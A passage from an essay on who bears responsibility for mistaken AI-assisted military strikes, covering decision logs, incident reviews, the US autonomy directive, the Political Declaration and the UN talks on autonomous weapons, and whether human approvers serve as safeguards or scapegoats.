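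A handler has no more time than any other operator, but Wood expects a handler's quick judgements to be better. He compares them to a tank commander's sense that something is wrong with his vehicle. This is plausible for a soldier who has used one robot for months, but less so for an operator whose software proposes targets hundreds of kilometres away. People need feedback to develop good intuitions, and that operator may never find out which strikes killed civilians. An update can also change the software's behaviour overnight. Wood acknowledges that networked AI, unlike dogs, can spread one mistake across many weapons.

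Familiarity can also produce the wrong kind of trust. Wood recalls a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot. He wants handlers to treat the machine as a partner while remembering that it is replaceable, and expects that armies will always struggle with this balance.

Wood holds that the handler is responsible for what the AI does, and presents this as an answer to the responsibility gap. This does identify someone who must answer, but a careful handler whose dog bites without warning does not deserve punishment. The objection to Champagne and Tonkens's officer, who accepts responsibility in advance, also applies here. Blaming the handler is fair only if the army provided the training and honoured refusals. Otherwise, the handler would be in the same position as the operator with 20 seconds.

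### Names, records and reviews

Naming a responsible officer before the attack helps with the problem of many hands, since investigators know whom to question first. This is fair only if the officer controls the things that make errors likely, such as the time allowed for each target. There is little evidence that naming someone changes attitudes, and in the Nigerian scenario, promising accountable officers had no measurable effect on support.

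**Decision logs.** A log that records only approvals makes the operator's part in a mistake easy to see and the commander's almost invisible. A fairer log would also record the age of the data, the warnings on the screen, the checks available and the order that set the pace. Such a log could settle whether staff saw alerts about old data before the Minab strike. Recordings from the Vincennes shifted blame towards the crew, so logs can affect an inquiry, but whether they affect the public's judgement is unknown.

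The evidence on testing records is better, though it comes from civilian settings. If the results of the radiology experiments and of Carro and Lagnado's developer story carry over to weapons, published error rates could protect operators who overrule unreliable software, and leaders would gain little by avoiding tests.

Militaries do not always maintain the necessary monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early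 stage, which may partly excuse these gaps. The division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

**Incident review.** A review can find causes that no single log contains. According to War on the Rocks, the inquiry into the mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Such a reconstruction would be impossible if an AI selected targets in a way nobody could trace. The Kabul strike killed ten civilians, but the review led to no punishment. Civil aviation separates safety investigations from the assignment of blame because witnesses speak more freely when they do not fear punishment. An army that copies this needs a separate inquiry into fault, or the families will get an explanation but nobody will be held accountable for the deaths.

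**Duties on makers.** Companies could be required to disclose known failures, keep records of training data and warn users when an update changes a system's behaviour. The Pentagon already applies similar rules to some software. Under guidance that took effect in September 2026, developers remain accountable for code that an AI writes and must treat it as unverified, and a human must review any change that affects safety. Developers must also record which models and major datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Applying the same rule to an AI's target labels would require time to check them before every attack.

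McManus and colleagues found that the public is ready to blame manufacturers, and placing duties on manufacturers would fit that view. Those duties would be hard to enforce, as relatives of the Iran Air passengers discovered when they sued the builders of Aegis.

### The American rules

American policy does not require a human in the loop. It comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, but it sets conditions:

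- The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch functions on and off.
- The armed services must test the weapon realistically, including against enemy countermeasures, and certify that its operators have been trained.
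- Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development. A similar group must approve them again before fielding.

The main exception to this senior approval requirement is for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

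The directive covers building and approving weapons in more detail than what happens after a wrongful attack. It requires people who authorise or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, but sets no procedure of its own for deciding who was at fault. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns that include accountability.

It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software like Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve, seems to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more software under senior review. A program that only makes recommendations might still escape that review, though it could lead a hurried operator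 to the same mistake.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no updated version appears to have been published. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but it does so in a paragraph about free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The memorandum contains no equivalent sentence about foreign civilians killed by mistake in AI-assisted attacks.

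The order also affects what companies can be held responsible for. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier who withdraws support during a war, but a company that discovers a dangerous fault after delivery may be able only to warn the government. The company would still be to blame for poor design or for hiding the fault, but officials who ignored its warning would deserve most of the blame for what followed.

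The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but NDTV reports that the doctrine does not provide them. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft law requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (as worded in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A law can assign this kind of responsibility to an operator without giving her any more time.

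### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states agree to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. They also agree that defence personnel should be able to audit the methods and data. The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons. However, it is not legally binding and gives victims no way to make a complaint.

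Allied standards use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". This flexibility lets one rule cover both a missile interceptor and a drone over a city. It also makes a breach hard to prove, because an officer who allowed 20 seconds can argue that this was appropriate in the circumstances.

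States have discussed more specific rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group reached consensus on a text of "elements for an instrument" but left open whether the elements should be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

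The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss radio and television. The conference's decision does not itself restrict any weapon. It gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument for states to adopt and to recommend whether it should be binding.

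Most states favour a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross maintains that users of these weapons may be unable to predict and limit their effects, as the law protecting civilians requires. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire them. Campaigners argue in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that rules will be harder to agree once armies depend on the weapons.

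Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Russia has long considered that law sufficient, and India has called a treaty premature. At the 2021 review conference, the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, while Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations. American planners also have a military reason to resist limits, since they expect to lose radio contact with their weapons in a war in the Pacific and believe that rivals' progress may force them to adopt full autonomy.

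The convention works by consensus, so a few states can stop a treaty there. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either ban, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind some of the main producers. Supporters would have to rely on the stigma that a ban can attach to a weapon even among states that reject it.

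A treaty would help assign blame mainly by making the rules more precise. If it banned autonomous weapons that target people, and a country made violating the ban a crime, prosecutors there could ask whether a commander knowingly deployed such a weapon instead of arguing about whether his judgement was "appropriate". This would help most when a weapon was deployed unlawfully, but it would do little about Minab, where people approved a target from an old record.

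### Safeguard or scapegoat

Officials often answer concerns about AI by pointing to the human who approves each strike. There is a good case for having a human approver, because courts can try a person but not a program, an approver can notice what the software missed, and a name in the log gives investigators somewhere to start. Requiring approval may also slow an army down enough for someone to raise a doubt.

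Bo is sceptical, and cites studies of aviation accidents that describe the pattern Elish calls the moral crumple zone. She argues that people and machines together produce errors in AI-assisted targeting, so accountability should cover the whole system, including the programmers and the people who label its data. She also quotes the lawyer Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who say that those who prepare a strike can blame the commander's demands while the commander blames the information they gave him. When software is added to this chain, everyone in it can blame the software too.

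The medical experiment partly supports the claim that an approver draws blame away from others, since responsibility apparently moved to the designers and the hospital board only when the nurse had no part in the decisions. An approver with little real control could therefore protect an army's leaders and suppliers from blame, though the second study suggests that this protection weakens once design failures become known. Neither result shows that armies use approvers in order to deflect blame.

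In the military cases of Patriot, Kabul and Minab, human approval or supervision did not lead to accountability, nor did it make anyone a scapegoat. A junior operator in a less famous case might fare worse, but such cases rarely become public.

An army can test whether its approvers exercise real control. Airport security machines insert images of fake weapons into real luggage scans to check that screeners are paying attention. A targeting system could insert targets that its testers know to be wrong and block any attack on them. If the operator with 60 targets a day catches two of every 20 planted errors, and the software is right 90% of the time, then at that rate she would miss about 5.4 of the day's six real errors. A commander who had seen that result and still left her 20 seconds per target could not reasonably point to her approval as the safeguard, and most of the blame for the next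 wrongful strike would be his.
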